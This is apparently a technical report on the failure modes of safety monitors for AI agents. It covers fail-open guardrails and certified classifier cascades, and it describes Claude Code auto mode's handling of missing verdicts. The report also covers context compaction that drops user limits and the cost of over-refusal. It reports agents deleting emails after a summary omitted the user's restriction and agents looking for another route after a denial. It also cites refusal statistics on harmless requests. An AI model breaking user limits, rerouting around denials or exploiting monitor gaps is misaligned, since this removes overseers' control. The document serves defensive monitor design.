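This scheme doesn't cover two other parts of auto mode. One is a probe that scans web pages, files and other tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. If the probe fails, the classifier still gives the same verdict on the same action, but the agent may propose more dangerous actions because it gets no warning. To avoid this, the system could hold back each tool result until the scan finishes.

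One check runs when an agent delegates work to a second agent, or subagent. The classifier that monitors the subagent treats the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the user never requested can look authorised. The check has to catch this before the work starts. If the check cannot finish, the system should refuse the delegation, because later checks lack the information to correct the mistake.

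### Reliable stages can form an unreliable cascade

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that developers cannot avoid these problems for one common guarantee by building a cascade from classifiers proven to have that guarantee.

The guarantee is local robustness at an input x, which means that the classifier gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of x. For an image, this might mean that no attacker can change the label by altering each pixel slightly. A certifier checks this property, and it is sound if it issues a certificate only when the property holds. The cascade runs its classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer with its certificate. If no answer is certified, it returns the last classifier's label without a certificate.

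Suppose each input is a single number and ε is 1. Classifier A labels numbers of 0 or more "safe", and classifier B labels numbers of 3 or more "safe". Each certifies its answer if no number within 1 would get a different label from that classifier. The cascade asks A first:

| Input | Classifier A | Classifier B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | safe, not certified | unsafe, certified | unsafe, certified |
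| 1.2 | safe, certified | not asked | safe, certified |

At 0.5, the cascade certifies that no input within a distance of 1 gets a different label. But 1.2 is 0.7 away, and the cascade labels it "safe". Both classifiers' certificates are correct, but each covers only that classifier's own labels, and moving from 0.5 to 1.2 changes which classifier the cascade uses. Mangal and colleagues use a counterexample of this form to prove that a cascade of soundly certified classifiers can be unsound.

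This is consistent with the earlier result that a monitor is sound if each of its clearing stages clears only safe actions. Whether an action is safe doesn't depend on which stage examines it. But local robustness compares the outputs for two inputs, and the comparison fails if different classifiers produce them.

A certified cascade can also become more permissive when it loses a stage. Suppose B comes first and the input is 1.5. B certifies "unsafe", so the cascade refuses. If B fails, A certifies "safe" and the cascade allows the same input.

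Mangal and colleagues showed that the unsoundness matters in practice by attacking existing cascades of image classifiers. One cascade for handwritten digits gave correct, certified answers on 96.3% of test images. For 88.7% of those images, the attack found a change within the certified distance that altered the answer. The cascade's accuracy under attack was 11.2%, whereas its best single classifier gave correct, soundly certified answers on 95.5% of the images. On colour photographs, the attack succeeded against 3% to 18% of the certified answers. These results apply directly only where distance has a clear meaning, as it does for pixel values. The distance between two shell commands is much harder to define.

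Mangal and colleagues prove that a weighted vote can preserve the guarantee. The certified votes for the winning label must outweigh all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other single label. With only two labels, more than half of the total vote must be certified "safe" before a monitor allows an action.

This rule also handles a shortage of compute well. If a classifier fails or runs out of time, the monitor still includes that classifier's share in the total but counts its vote as uncertified. Finishing another classifier can then add a certified "safe" vote but never remove one, so the monitor is monotone. But classifiers with more than half the vote must finish before the monitor can allow anything, which loses much of the compute that a cascade would save. On realistic data, Mangal and colleagues also found it difficult to improve on single classifiers by voting,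 because the classifiers have to be strong on different inputs and still overlap enough to form a majority.

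## What deployed monitors do on a timeout or an overlong input

When a monitor returns no verdict, what happens to the action depends on the program that called the monitor. Several companies document their products' defaults for this case, and the defaults differ.

### Three services that let content through

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, runs classifiers on each prompt and each reply. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* stated in April 2026 that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The reply arrives with HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, and the only sign that no filter ran is an error entry in the `content_filter_results` field.

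A blocked prompt, by contrast, produces status 400, and a blocked reply carries the label `content_filter`. An application that checks only for that status and label will treat an unfiltered reply as one that passed the filter. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error entry as well. Developers can make an application fail closed by withholding the reply when that entry appears, but they have to write that rule themselves. Microsoft gives no reason for its default.

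Algolia, a search company, lets customers build chat agents with "guardrails", in which a separate language model checks messages and replies against categories the customer wants to block. As of July 2026, content passes if this model times out, returns an error or hits a rate limit. Algolia says guardrail outages should not disrupt the agent. Developers see an error in the test environment, but in production the guardrails "fail open silently". Some possible causes, such as an expired key or a wrong model name, persist until someone fixes them. A guardrail could therefore stop checking when its key expires, and nobody might notice for months.

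Grafana, which makes monitoring software, offers guards that an application calls before each request to a language model. In November 2026, Grafana's *Set up guards* listed a timeout of five seconds and a setting called `failOpen`, which is on unless the customer switches it off. With `failOpen` on, the application goes ahead with the request if it cannot reach the guard service. One kind of guard blocks tools, such as `shell_exec`, by name. Comparing a name with a list takes almost no compute, but the list sits on Grafana's service, so the application cannot check it when the service is unreachable. A copy of the list inside the application would still work during an outage.

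Grafana made the opposite choice for stored conversations. Before storing one, it can remove text that matches the customer's redaction rules. If it cannot load the rules, it applies the last set it loaded, and if it has none, it rejects the data with a retryable error. Grafana does not explain the difference, but a delayed record probably bothers customers less than a blocked request. Falling back on older rules is not fully conservative, because if a customer has just added a rule for passport numbers, Grafana will store those numbers unredacted.

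In all three products, the check is a flagging stage, so skipping it when it fails makes the product more permissive just when compute is short. Cedar similarly becomes more permissive when it ignores a faulty "forbid" rule.

### How Claude Code handles a missing verdict

Claude Code's auto mode refuses in most of these situations. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now checks each action as part of the agent's own model request. If the server does not review a session, Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier. If the server reviews the session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks that action, as Anthropic explained in November 2026.

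The agent receives a different message for each kind of failure. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Error reference* gave the wording for a classifier reply that Claude Code cannot parse: "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". When the classifier model is unavailable, the message says that auto mode "cannot determine the safety" of the action, and newer versions often add a cause, such as "timed out" or "overloaded". By late November, Anthropic described these cases:

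| Why there is no verdict | What happens to the action | Does retrying help? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier model is overloaded or unreachable | denied | usually, after a few seconds |
| Claude Code cannot parse the classifier's reply | denied | usually |
| A separate safety filter rejects the classifier's request because of earlier content | denied | no, the same content triggers the filter again |
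| The conversation is too long for Claude Code's classifier, and Claude Code cannot shorten it | the user decides, or it does not run if there is nobody to ask | only once the conversation is shorter |
| The server returns no verdict | denied | sometimes; the message tells the agent |

File reads and edits inside the project never go to the classifier, so they still work during all these failures. The agent keeps only the permissions that need little compute, so this part of auto mode fails conservatively.

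A denial of this kind normally applies to one attempt, so the agent may propose the action again. To prevent endless retries, Claude Code sometimes waits before returning the denial, and it ends the agent's turn after the server returns ten responses in a row without a verdict. Before version 2.1.280, it denied each action immediately and never ended the turn for this reason.

Denials of network access from the sandbox used to last longer. In September 2026, Anthropic described a cache that reused the classifier's verdict on each host. If the classifier had evaluated a request and refused it, the refusal lasted for the rest of the turn, or for the rest of the run in a session without a user. If the conversation had been too long to check, the refusal lasted only until new content arrived or Claude Code shortened the transcript. Treating the two cases differently is sensible, because a request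 that couldn't be checked should be checked again as soon as the check might succeed. By November, the classifier instead reviewed the hosts together with the command that needed them, and its approval covered only that command.

### Asking a person, and having nobody to ask

Auto mode pauses and permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and users cannot change these thresholds. Denials caused by the separate safety filter do not count towards either threshold, since they are not evidence about the agent's behaviour.

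When a conversation becomes too long for the classifier and the user decides instead, a dangerous command may be more likely to run. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Conversations also reach that length late in a session, when the testers were least attentive, although auto mode's users will have seen fewer prompts by then. To satisfy the monotone condition, the system would have to keep the action blocked until the classifier could check it.

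Scripts often run Claude Code non-interactively, with no user to ask. In May 2026, such a run aborted if the transcript grew too long for the classifier. By November, the action being checked did not run in that case, but the agent carried on with other work. The same happened when repeated blocks reached a threshold. But after ten responses without a server verdict, the run ends with an error.

Claude Code also limits how long the user has to approve a command that would delete an essential folder, such as their home directory. In the terminal, the prompt shows a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers in time, Claude Code denies the command and suggests an alternative to the agent. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

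Auto mode does not always refuse when its classifier is unavailable. The classifier normally reviews a subagent's work and report when the subagent finishes its task. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. Skipping this review is less serious than letting a command run unchecked, because each of the subagent's actions has already gone through the normal checks. But nothing forces the main agent to follow the note.

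### What a monitor can conclude about text it has not read

When a transcript exceeds its context window, a monitor must read part of it, split it into pieces or summarise it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives a condition that applies to all three options. A monitor can answer a question without error if and only if any two histories that look the same to it call for the same answer. Suppose two transcripts share their first 100,000 tokens, but the user later writes "don't push" in only one of them. A monitor that reads only those tokens must give the same verdict on a push in both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

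A cautious monitor resolves the ambiguity by refusing. Let v_b(h) be the part of transcript h that the monitor reads at budget b. The monitor allows an action only if

the action is safe in every transcript h′ with v_b(h′) = v_b(h).

The set of transcripts that match what the monitor has read is an over-approximation: it always includes the real transcript, so the monitor is sound. If a larger budget only adds to what the monitor reads, fewer transcripts match. Every action allowed at the smaller budget is still allowed at the larger one, so the monitor is also monotone.

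A monitor that *reads only the beginning* of an overlong input can detect what happened there but can't rule out later events. It may see that the agent opened a file of passwords, which is enough to refuse an upload. It can't confirm that an approval still stands, because the user may have withdrawn it in the unread part. If the monitor applied the rule above strictly, it would refuse almost everything, since an unread message could always contain a prohibition. A monitor that reads only the end misses limits the user set at the start.

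*Splitting into pieces* works if safe pieces always make a safe whole. This holds for a password search if every password lies entirely within at least one piece. To ensure that, with pieces of L characters and passwords of at most m, each piece should begin L − m + 1 characters after the previous one. With pieces of 100,000 characters and passwords of up to 200, neighbouring pieces overlap by only 199 characters. The monitor must finish every piece before it allows anything. Mistaken blocks also add up across pieces, so a check that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pieces may block up to 5% of harmless transcripts with five pieces.

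Splitting the input misses harms that depend on actions in different pieces, such as reading a confidential file in one piece and uploading it in another. To catch these, the monitor has to list the relevant facts from each piece and then consider the lists together. These lists are summaries, so they carry the same risks as any other summary.

### When a summary loses the user's limit

When an agent's context window is nearly full, the agent can compact its history by replacing older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects limits set by the user, prompted by a reported incident in which an agent deleted emails. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, the system compacted the conversation. They then sent a scripted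 message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the user's limit in only 25 sessions. The agent broke the limit in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary omitted it.

The problem extends beyond one agent. In a larger test of several compaction methods, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept, on average, 17% of the limits users had set. On one set of transcripts, about 90% of the limits survived when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer did at 100,000. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none of the limits stated at the start.

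Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, varied the size of the summary. The rules were workplace policies, such as "never email anyone outside the company", and some general safety rules. Cutting the summary budget from 300 words to 15 lowered the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised the share of sessions with violations from 7% to 28%. In a separate test, one model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary, so the missing rule, rather than the length of the conversation, probably caused the violations.

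These experiments measured whether agents obey, but a monitor that reads the compacted transcript loses the same information. Anthropic warns of this for auto mode. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but it rereads the transcript for that instruction at every check. Compaction can remove the instruction, and then neither the agent nor the classifier can read it. Claude Code also compacts overlong conversations, so an action that fails to run on the first attempt could pass on the second only because the summary omitted the user's instruction.

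A summary does not have to preserve everything, because some omissions only add refusals:

| In the full transcript | In the summary | Possible effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't delete anything until I confirm" | nothing | allows a forbidden deletion |
| "You may force-push to the `test` branch" | nothing | refuses a permitted push |
| "You may force-push to the `test` branch" | "The user permits force pushes" | allows a force push to any branch |
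| The agent opened a file of passwords | nothing | allows an upload that leaks them |

A summary is safe if the monitor refuses on the summary whenever it would refuse on the full transcript. The summary must therefore keep every fact that could justify a refusal, including the limits on each approval and any later withdrawal, but it may drop approvals entirely. Access control has the same asymmetry, since leaving out a fact must never gain someone access.

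A summariser cannot reliably meet this condition, because it runs before the agent proposes its next action. Recording limits separately as they arrive is safer. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts limits and attaches them to each summary. It kept over 90% of the limits in their three main tests, but a monitor that loses even one limit in twenty is hard to trust. Storing every user message word for word avoids the extraction step. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use transcripts, 100,000 tokens contained only nine user messages on average, so storing them would often take little space. If the stored messages outgrow the window, the monitor should refuse. Code can also log events, such as the opening of a password file, without a language model.

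A limit needs enforcement even when it is preserved through compaction. Chen saw no violations after copying the rule back into the context following each compaction, which added about 47 tokens. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the user's limit in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. Such a rule works even if the limit is missing from every model's context.

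### Refusing by default in the calling program

The program that runs the agent's actions should refuse unless it holds a valid verdict that the action is safe. In outline:

```
verdict = UNKNOWN
reply = ask_monitor(action, deadline)
if reply is on time, readable and about this exact action:
    verdict = reply.verdict
if verdict == SAFE:
    run(action)
else:
    refuse(action, verdict)
```

The verdict starts as "unknown", so a timeout, a crash and a garbled reply all end in refusal without a rule for each. The test `verdict == SAFE` matters as much, because `verdict != UNSAFE` would behave identically whenever the check finished but would run every unknown action. Where refusing could cause damage, as in the database migration described earlier, `refuse` should start the fallback that the monitor has already approved.

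The server's reply must be about the exact action that will run, because the action may change after the server reviews it. Claude Code users can install hooks, which are scripts that can alter a tool call. If a hook changes a call after the review, Claude Code can deny the call.

Ferrando's system for monitoring agents follows similar rules. It translates each monitor's output into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error", and the surrounding program enforces the deadline. A late verdict cannot change a final decision. Ferrando proves that no unsafe effect occurs if every action passes through the monitor one at a time, the monitor rejects every unsafe action, and any failure blocks the action. Failing open breaks the last condition. A late "reject" cannot undo an action such as sending an email, whereas Algolia can still replace forbidden text after a user has begun to read it.

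With a separate code for "unknown", the agent can tell whether to retry and the operator can see that the monitor is failing. Azure reports that its filter did not run, but it sends that report alongside the text, so a careless application can ignore the report and still show the text. If the service returned an error instead of the text, the application would have nothing to show.

### Why the timer belongs outside the monitor

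Developers could instead tell a reasoning model to finish its check within 20 seconds and rely on it to do so. Recent evidence suggests this would often fail. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Claude Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9. GPT-6 Astra missed by a factor of only 1.2, but still exceeded the requested time by more than 5% in 34% of runs.

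Models had particular trouble keeping to short limits, which matter most for monitors. Fable exceeded the shortest limit for each task 79% of the time. In one run with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and similar clues from finished transcripts, the models' estimates of how long they had worked were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 5.4. The study used a timer outside the agent's container, where the agent could neither see nor change it.

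Models also poorly estimate how many more tokens they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four environments and found that all of them underestimated this more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. A monitor with this bias would keep expecting to finish until it was cut off. In *AgentTime*, forecasts of total running time were mostly too high, so the direction of the error depends on the model and the question. Neither study tested models as monitors, but a reasoning monitor has no better way to track time than an agent does.

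A model's estimate of whether it will finish a check is still useful if the estimate can only end the check early. Lin and colleagues stopped runs as soon as the model declared the task impossible, which saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A monitor could likewise stop a check it does not expect to finish and refuse the action, which frees compute for other actions. If the estimate is wrong, the monitor refuses unnecessarily. The model must not be able to extend the deadline.

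### Tests that cut the budget on purpose

A monitor that fails open looks normal as long as its checks finish, so developers have to make checks fail to expose the problem. They can run the same harmless and dangerous actions at several budgets and look for any action that passes at a small budget but not at a larger one. They must compare individual actions rather than totals, as with a swap to a cheaper model. If none of 300 randomly chosen actions shows such a reversal, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar actions would, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

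Other tests should interrupt each stage separately and in combination, seven cases for a monitor with three stages. They should also cover an unreadable reply, an expired key, a verdict that arrives just after the deadline and an input one token over the limit. A compaction test can state a restriction early in a conversation, force a summary and then propose an action that the restriction forbids.

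Some of these tests have to run in production. A test before launch would not catch a key that expires later, and Algolia's guardrails show an error in the test environment but not in live use. An operator can regularly send a harmless message that the guardrail should block, for example once an hour, and raise an alarm if it gets through.

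## What the extra refusals cost and how to reduce them

A monitor that refuses whatever it has not finished checking will block some harmless work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the monitor prevents, how often these refusals happen, and how people react to them. People who lose patience with a monitor tend to switch it off, which removes its protection entirely.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

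Suppose an action is dangerous with probability p. Allowing a dangerous action does harm H, and refusing a harmless one wastes work worth C. On average, allowing costs pH and refusing costs (1 − p)C. Refusing is therefore better when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H).

Both costs can be measured in time. The figures here are invented:

| Action | Cost of a needless refusal | Harm if the action is dangerous | Refuse when p exceeds |
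|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file under version control | 2 minutes | 10 minutes to restore the file | 17% |
| Deletion of a folder with no backup | 2 minutes | 80 hours to redo the work | 0.04% |

Suppose the check times out and one in 1,000 actions of each kind is dangerous. Allowing the unchecked edit loses 0.6 seconds on average, while refusing it loses almost 2 minutes, about 200 times as much. Allowing the deletion loses 4.8 minutes on average and refusing it loses 2, so the monitor should refuse the deletion.

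The case for failing open is strongest for the edit. It is probably similar for a guardrail that only keeps a shop's chatbot on topic, since an off-topic answer does little harm and a chatbot that doesn't answer loses customers. But failing open breaks the monotone condition, because the monitor allows some edits only when it is short of time. It also relies on p being the same during a shortage as at other times. If an attacker can cause timeouts, dangerous edits might be 200 times as common among unfinished checks. p would then be 20%, above the 17% threshold, and failing open would be the wrong choice even for edits.

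Even moderate estimates of harm can lead to many refusals. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about 2%. On a test set of 125 agent actions, the policy with the lowest total loss sent almost everything to a person. Turan had chosen mostly hard cases, and two-thirds of the set needed approval or a block, so ordinary traffic would need far fewer referrals. Turan also chose the 50-to-1 ratio. An operator has to choose a ratio too, and may set H too low if the harm would fall on somebody else, such as a customer whose data leaks.

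### A traffic spike in a two-stage monitor

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, described earlier, the quick check flagged 8.5% of harmless tool calls for a written review. Suppose a similar monitor receives 2,000 actions a second, nearly all harmless, and its second stage can review 100 a second. The quick check flags 170 a second, so the monitor refuses the 70 it has no capacity to review. At Anthropic's rates, a review would have allowed about 67 of those 70. The monitor now blocks roughly 75 actions a second in total, compared with 8 if it had enough compute. The second stage runs short of capacity above about 1,180 actions a second, the rate at which the quick check flags 100.

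Without the second stage, most long tasks are blocked at least once. If a task has 20 tool calls and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, 8% of tasks are blocked at least once. Losing the second stage raises the chance per call to 8.5% and the share of tasks blocked to 83%. The agent may still finish a blocked task by another route, but that takes time and more checks.

Retries make the overload worse. Suppose an agent resubmits each action that the monitor refused for lack of time, and the second stage picks at random from the requests it receives. Once the load settles, the result depends on how many attempts each action gets:

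| Attempts per action | Requests to the second stage, per second | Reviewed, per second | Actions finally refused, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 100 | 70 |
| 2 | about 280 | 100 | 70 |
| 4 | about 500 | 100 | 70 |
| 10 | about 1,180 | 100 | 70 |

The retries release no additional actions, because the second stage still reviews only 100. But the quick check runs on every attempt, so with ten attempts it has to run about 1,000 more times a second. If both stages share the same machines and a written review takes as much compute as 20 quick checks, those retries displace 50 reviews a second. Refusals then rise from 70 to at least 120, and the new refusals cause more retries.

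Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, describes a case with no effective limit on retries. A server that can accept 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. The 100 that fail are retried a second later, so 200 requests fail, then 300, and so on. In our example, the backlog would grow by 70 a second and reach 4,200 after a minute.

The overload can then outlast the spike. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes retry storms in which a surge causes delays, the delays cause retries and the retries keep the system overloaded after the surge ends. If our traffic falls back to 1,000 actions a second, the quick check flags 85 of them and the second stage can handle 15 more each second, so clearing 4,200 waiting actions takes almost five minutes. If turning away retries uses 15% of the second stage's compute, it has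 no spare capacity and the backlog never clears.

Refusals are more complicated with agents than with ordinary software. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, points out that agents look for another way forward after a denial. An agent whose upload is refused may try a different command, which counts as a new action. A limit on repeats of the same request would miss that command, so the limit should apply to the whole session.

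### Refusals caused by other users

When customers share a monitor, one of them can use up the compute that the others need. Suppose a monitor is handling 1,000 actions a second without trouble, and one customer's agents start sending another 85 flagged actions a second. The second stage now receives 170 flagged actions a second and refuses 70, of which about 35 belong to other customers. Those customers have about two in five of their flagged actions refused, even though they did nothing unusual.

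A faulty loop in an agent's program or a deliberate attack could cause extra refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guardrails contribute to refusals, describes excessive blocking as an opening for denial of service, because an adversary who cannot get a harmful answer may still make the system refuse ordinary requests.

If the monitor failed open, the same flood would release 70 flagged actions a second without review, and the attacker could hide a dangerous one among them. A conservative monitor would refuse those actions, so users might lose work instead. That is the better failure for most agents, but an attacker could still weaken the monitor indirectly, because an operator may disable it to get customers working again.

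### How often safeguards refuse harmless requests

Safeguards block some harmless traffic even when they have all the compute they need, and refusals during a shortage add to this. On real harmless text traffic, variants of the guard model in *PGuard* (2026) blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of users' requests and 2.3% to 2.8% of the model's replies. On traffic with images, they blocked at most 0.6% of requests.

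Rates are usually higher on requests that look dangerous but are not. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three requests about protein design. Within each set the task was the same, but the protein came from a human, from a serious pathogen, or from an even more tightly controlled organism or toxin. They also wrote 15 clearly harmful requests as a control. These are some of the refusal rates from May 2026:

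| Model | Human protein | Most tightly controlled group | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |

Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of the harmless requests more than doubled. The extra refusals could not have improved detection on this test, because Opus 4.6 already refused everything in the last two columns. Grok refused the clearly harmful requests just as reliably, but only 3% of the harmless ones. The middle column is harder to judge, because those requests describe legitimate research and refusing them is not always correct. Weidener and colleagues note that almost all of Anthropic's refusals gave the same policy reason. This suggests a separate filter,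 in which case the figures describe the whole service and not just the model.

Several safeguards together can refuse more than any one of them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model with no effective safeguard refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. Putting a guard model in front of it raised the number unanswered to 26, and so did using a probe instead. If the model refuses the same 8 each time, each safeguard adds 18, so using both would leave between 26 and 44 prompts unanswered, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

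*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 mostly blocked too much, while LlamaGuard-4 and WildGuard mostly let too much through. Only a few were reasonably balanced. An operator whose guard model already blocks too much has less room for further refusals during a shortage.

### Refusals that are no better than chance

Any monitor can reduce bad results by refusing more, so a useful monitor must do better than one that refuses the same number of actions at random. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) applied this test to a monitor that looks for wrong answers rather than dangerous actions. The monitor withheld an agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned.

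With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld about a third of 600 answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random withholding at the same rate would have lowered it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold.

Those figures relied on a crude comparison of texts. Gurram then checked 475 of the tasks against what the tools should have returned. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of them. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong. A random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers, so the monitor did worse than chance. Some of the gap may be noise, because identical runs disagreed on about 15% of the tasks. But Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduced errors for every model that called tools.

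The rule against unexplained numbers caused much of the damage. By the crude measure, only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld after tool errors. It also reacted to the numbers in numbered lists and to parts of dates.

Developers should run the same comparison with random blocking on whatever their monitor does in a shortage. Claude Code's quick check stopped about 93% of overeager actions, whereas blocking the same share of all actions (8.5%) at random would have stopped only 8.5% of them. A fallback that blocked every action from newly opened accounts might stop few more dangerous actions than random blocking would.

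### What people do when checks get in the way

Extra caution can also let more overeager actions through if it leads users to turn the monitor off. In March 2026, the quick check alone missed 6.6% of real overeager actions, and the two stages together missed 17%. Suppose the second stage fails for weeks, leaving only the quick check, which blocks more actions. If more than about 11% of users respond by turning the monitor off, and their agents are as risky as everyone else's, more overeager actions get through than before the failure.

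Many people might well bypass a monitor that refuses too often. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. Users approved 97% of the prompts they saw.

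In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Adding human review of every prompt to the classifier would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Different kinds of users may have chosen each mode, and a model graded the sessions. Anthropic sells the product, and all these figures support its decision to make auto mode the default.

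Independent studies describe the same behaviour, though with less precise numbers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking. Some of these users had accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they grew less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when pressed for time.

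### Outages that began in a security check

On 18 November 2025, a failed check blocked a good part of the web for about three hours (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites, and it scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads its list of features from a file. To save memory, the software had room for 200 features, and it normally used about 60. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates and took it over the limit.

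Parts of the network failed in different ways:

| Part of the network | What happened |
|---|---|
| New traffic software | crashed and returned errors for traffic that needed the bot check |
| Old traffic software | gave every request a score of zero, so customers' anti-bot rules blocked real visitors |
| Login service for companies' internal applications | refused most new logins but left existing sessions alone |
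| Email filter | kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately |

The first three blocked harmless traffic, while the fourth became more permissive because it kept running after losing a source of information. Customers on the old software who did not use the bot score noticed nothing. After Cloudflare restored the file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded its dashboard for most of another hour.

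Some organisations may have reduced their protection to stay online. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies to ask afterwards, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or set up new services "just for now", and whether anyone planned to undo these changes.

Cloudflare had a second outage in December, which it traced to an urgent change in a security tool. Security components may be especially prone to such failures because their developers have to update them quickly as attackers change tactics.

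By May 2026, Cloudflare had changed its software to keep using the last working version when such a file is unreadable, which it calls "fail stale". If there is no working version, the bot check fails open. Other components fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The decision rule supports failing open for bot scores on a public website, because an outage turns away every visitor, while an hour without filtering mostly lets in some unwanted bots. The rule would not support failing open for an agent that can delete a database.

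Google made a similar decision after an outage in June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. A system that checks requests against policies and quotas crashed when it read a policy with blank fields, and requests to Google's cloud services failed around the world. Google switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes, but in one large region the restarting checkers overloaded their shared database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google said it would make the component fail open. That is reasonable for quotas, because a mistake only lets a customer use too much for a while. But the same system also handles authorisation, and skipping that check could give strangers access to a customer's data.

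### Spare compute

Adding machines to the second stage removes the extra refusals without changing any verdict. In our example, the operator needs capacity for 170 reviews a second instead of 100. At an ordinary 1,000 actions a second, half of that capacity would be idle. Google also plans its services with spare capacity. If each cluster of servers can take 5,000 requests a second and the peak is 19,000, it runs six clusters, two more than the load requires.

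If this is too expensive, the operator can reserve part of the existing capacity for the actions whose refusal would do the most harm. Suppose 20 of the 170 flagged actions each second are repairs to services that customers are using. The second stage reviews those first, then uses its remaining capacity to review 80 of the other 150. The monitor stays monotone if the priority order is the same at every load. The label "repair" must come from the operator or the user, because an agent could mark everything urgent to get its work done. Fallback commands also need reserved compute when stopping halfway would be unsafe, as in the database migration described earlier.

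Google's *Handling Overload* suggests that an overloaded search service look through only a small part of its material and return a slightly worse answer. A monitor can't do the same, because if it scans only a tenth of the files for passwords, it still has to refuse the upload in case the rest contain any.

Google also warns that unused code paths often do not work, and recommends regularly running a few servers close to overload. Doing this with a monitor would test its refusals as well as its capacity.

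### Waiting instead of refusing

The monitor can also hold flagged actions until the second stage can check them. If the spike is short, the actions get the same verdicts they would have had otherwise, and no work is lost. For example, if 2,000 actions a second arrive for 25 seconds, 1,750 flagged actions build up. None waits longer than 17.5 seconds, and the queue clears about two minutes after traffic returns to 1,000 a second.

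If the spike continues, waiting becomes worse than refusing. The wait for a new action grows by 0.7 seconds every second. If each agent gives up after 20 seconds, then about 50 seconds into the spike, a second stage that works through the queue in order is still doing 100 reviews a second, but only of actions whose agents have already left. The monitor should therefore discard expired actions before reviewing them and immediately refuse new ones when the queue is too long to reach them in time. Google suggests short queues for steady traffic, or serving the newest request first.

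An action may also become dangerous while it waits for approval. A push to an empty branch is harmless, but a colleague may add work to that branch in the meantime. Right before the action runs, the monitor needs to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.

### A list of actions that need no review

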